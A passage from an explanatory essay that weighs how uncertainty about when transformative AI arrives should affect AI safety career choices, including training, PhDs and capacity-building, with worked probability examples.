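4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Kidd wrote the post in 30 minutes after a few hours of thought, and he was happy for people to choose other dates. Anyone doing the exercise in December 2026 would need to, since 2027 is weeks away. He also suggested mixing the plans if someone can't accept the risk of achieving almost nothing. Step 4 is weak because it gives each plan credit only for its own date, and a plan that does fairly well whenever AI arrives could be better than all three.

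A commenter on Kidd's post thought people overestimate how many years of experience they need. A few people had made useful contributions in their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. The commenter also expected the field to grow, and thought being one of 300 researchers was more useful than being one of 1,500. Another commenter advised people who think they could be great researchers in ten years to try some research before committing to a PhD. Otherwise they could train for years before finding out they don't like the work or aren't good at it.

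Ord is more favourable to slow projects, such as doing a PhD or founding a research field, than most people who expect AI soon. In his Forethought essay, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival. This is plausible because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. But his guess depends on his fairly late forecast for transformative AI.

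Some of Ord's readers agree that AI's arrival date is very uncertain but still think most people should focus on the chance that it comes early. They argue that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to help, so each one matters more, and the danger is greater because the world is less prepared. Early arrival is also easier to plan for because the world will still resemble the present one, and work aimed at it often remains useful if AI comes later. Ord partly agrees, saying that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

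Forethought tried to quantify the disagreement by comparing two cases, one in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and one in which this happens by the end of 2035. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case, mainly because a few people are less likely to seize control. Reducing the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The calculation leaves out how likely each date is.

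The two people who made these estimates find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that standard. They are less convinced about funders, who could find more good ways to spend money by 2035. They call many of their inputs guesses, and say they could easily have favored a different date if they had done the exercise on another day. Beginners, like funders, can do more if they have longer to prepare.

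Replying to Elmore in April 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote that people could get about ten times more leverage by investing in their skills and connections, in organisations or in movements. He thought this could easily make up for the chance of being too late, but he didn't show how he got the tenfold figure. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he compared a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential position in government, and put the difference at perhaps 10 or 100 times.

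If training makes someone ten times as useful, it can be worthwhile even when the chance of finishing in time is not much above 10%, ignoring any work done in the meantime. But Todd's official needed ten years. If AI has a one in three chance of arriving each year, the chance of having ten years is less than 2%, and a tenfold gain is far too small to justify the risk. On the Metaculus forecast for general AI, the chance of having ten years is about one in four, so the same gain would be enough. A figure for government careers may also be too high for research.

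Todd recommends planning for a date slightly later than the shortest scenario. He thinks younger people should generally prepare for medium-term scenarios, while established people can focus on short ones. He thinks the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of extra help. But the crossing point depends on the units used to measure each, so it is better to multiply the two and look for the year with the highest result.

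Suppose a trainee doubles her ability in each of the first two years and improves by 20% in the third, while the chance that AI hasn't arrived falls by a third each year. Her ability times that chance starts at 1, then becomes 1.33, 1.78 and 1.42 after one, two and three years. It is highest after two years, so she should start contributing then.

### One graduate, two answers

A computer science graduate has offers for a job running evaluations for a senior researcher and for a PhD. The table gives assumed values, on an arbitrary scale, for everything she would achieve before AI arrives.

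| Choice | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2033 | AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Start the PhD | 1 | 20 | 30 |

The job's value hardly rises after 2028 because she assumes agents will soon take over the work. Her decision then depends on how much weight she gives each date.

| Weighting | Job | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for 2028, 20% for 2033, 10% for 2045 | **10.6** | 7.7 |
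| 30% for 2028, 40% for 2033, 30% for 2045 | 11.4 | **17.3** |
| Same probabilities as the second row, but results count five times as much if AI arrives in 2028 | **23.4** | 18.5 |

With the first set of probabilities she should take the job, and with the second she should start the PhD. The third row uses the same forecast as the second, but the job is the better choice again, so two people can agree about when AI will arrive and still give her opposite advice. On the second forecast, the job is better only if results in the 2028 case count more than 3.2 times as much.

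People who tell her to contribute now rely on that extra weight, or on a short forecast. Kidd assumes instead that newcomers can do little in the near term. If the job would achieve only 2 by 2028 instead of 10, results in that case would have to count nearly 29 times as much. Elmore's point about useful work along the way also favours the PhD. If the graduate could achieve 5 by 2028 as a student instead of 1, the PhD would win even in the third row, by 24.5 to 23.4.

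### The case for capacity-building

An experienced researcher can also bring more people into the field. Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, argues that this is massively underrated. A researcher who persuades one equally talented friend to spend the rest of their career in the field nearly doubles her own lifetime contribution. Bergal thinks many of the people who only just get hired by larger safety organisations could do more good by founding or helping to start capacity-building organisations.

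Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. A quarter named a university group, and only 2% named MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

Bergal acknowledges several possible biases. Her team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grants because it was running the survey. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a figure of over 60% from a Coefficient Giving survey, but this appears to be the same evidence. Neither figure measures how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

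Recruiting also adds a delay before the training lag begins. Suppose an independent researcher spends a year recruiting instead of doing research, and at the end of that year one person joins the field who otherwise never would have. The table shows the expected years of independent research before AI arrives, assuming the recruit is as good as the recruiter and stays.

| Arrival of AI | A year of her own research | One recruit who needs 2.5 years | One recruit who needs 1 year |
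|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time in 3 years | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Constant yearly risk, median 2 years | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Constant yearly risk, median 6 years | 0.94 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

If AI is sure to arrive within three years, she should do the research herself unless she can recruit at least five people who train within a year. If the median arrival time is two years, doing the research herself and recruiting someone who needs 2.5 years to train are about equally good. If the median is six years, recruiting is far better. The case for capacity-building therefore depends on recruits becoming useful quickly or on a good chance that AI arrives late. A commenter on Bergal's post reported often seeing people, including some university students, do useful work within a year. But supervised work also takes up a supervisor's time, which the table leaves out.

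Another commenter expects AI safety funding to grow a lot soon, partly from Anthropic donors. The field will then need more people and organisations to fund, and these take time to develop, so starting early is valuable.

Recruits can also do harm by making AI arrive sooner. One commenter argued that concern about existential risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that capacity-building has probably done more harm than good if those companies count as its results. Others replied that capacity-building should then also get credit for the whole movement that takes these risks seriously. According to a further comment, eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one working on capabilities. The commenter guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers. Even if that guess is right, counting jobs isn't enough to show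 whether recruits do more good than harm, because some safety research also helps companies build more capable models.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal he didn't know how many of the people she had in mind could start such organisations, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wants people who are already doing research to spend more time on capacity-building. A researcher who spends 15 hours mentoring a fellow uses less than 1% of a working year, so she can help train someone without committing the whole year to work that only helps if AI arrives late.
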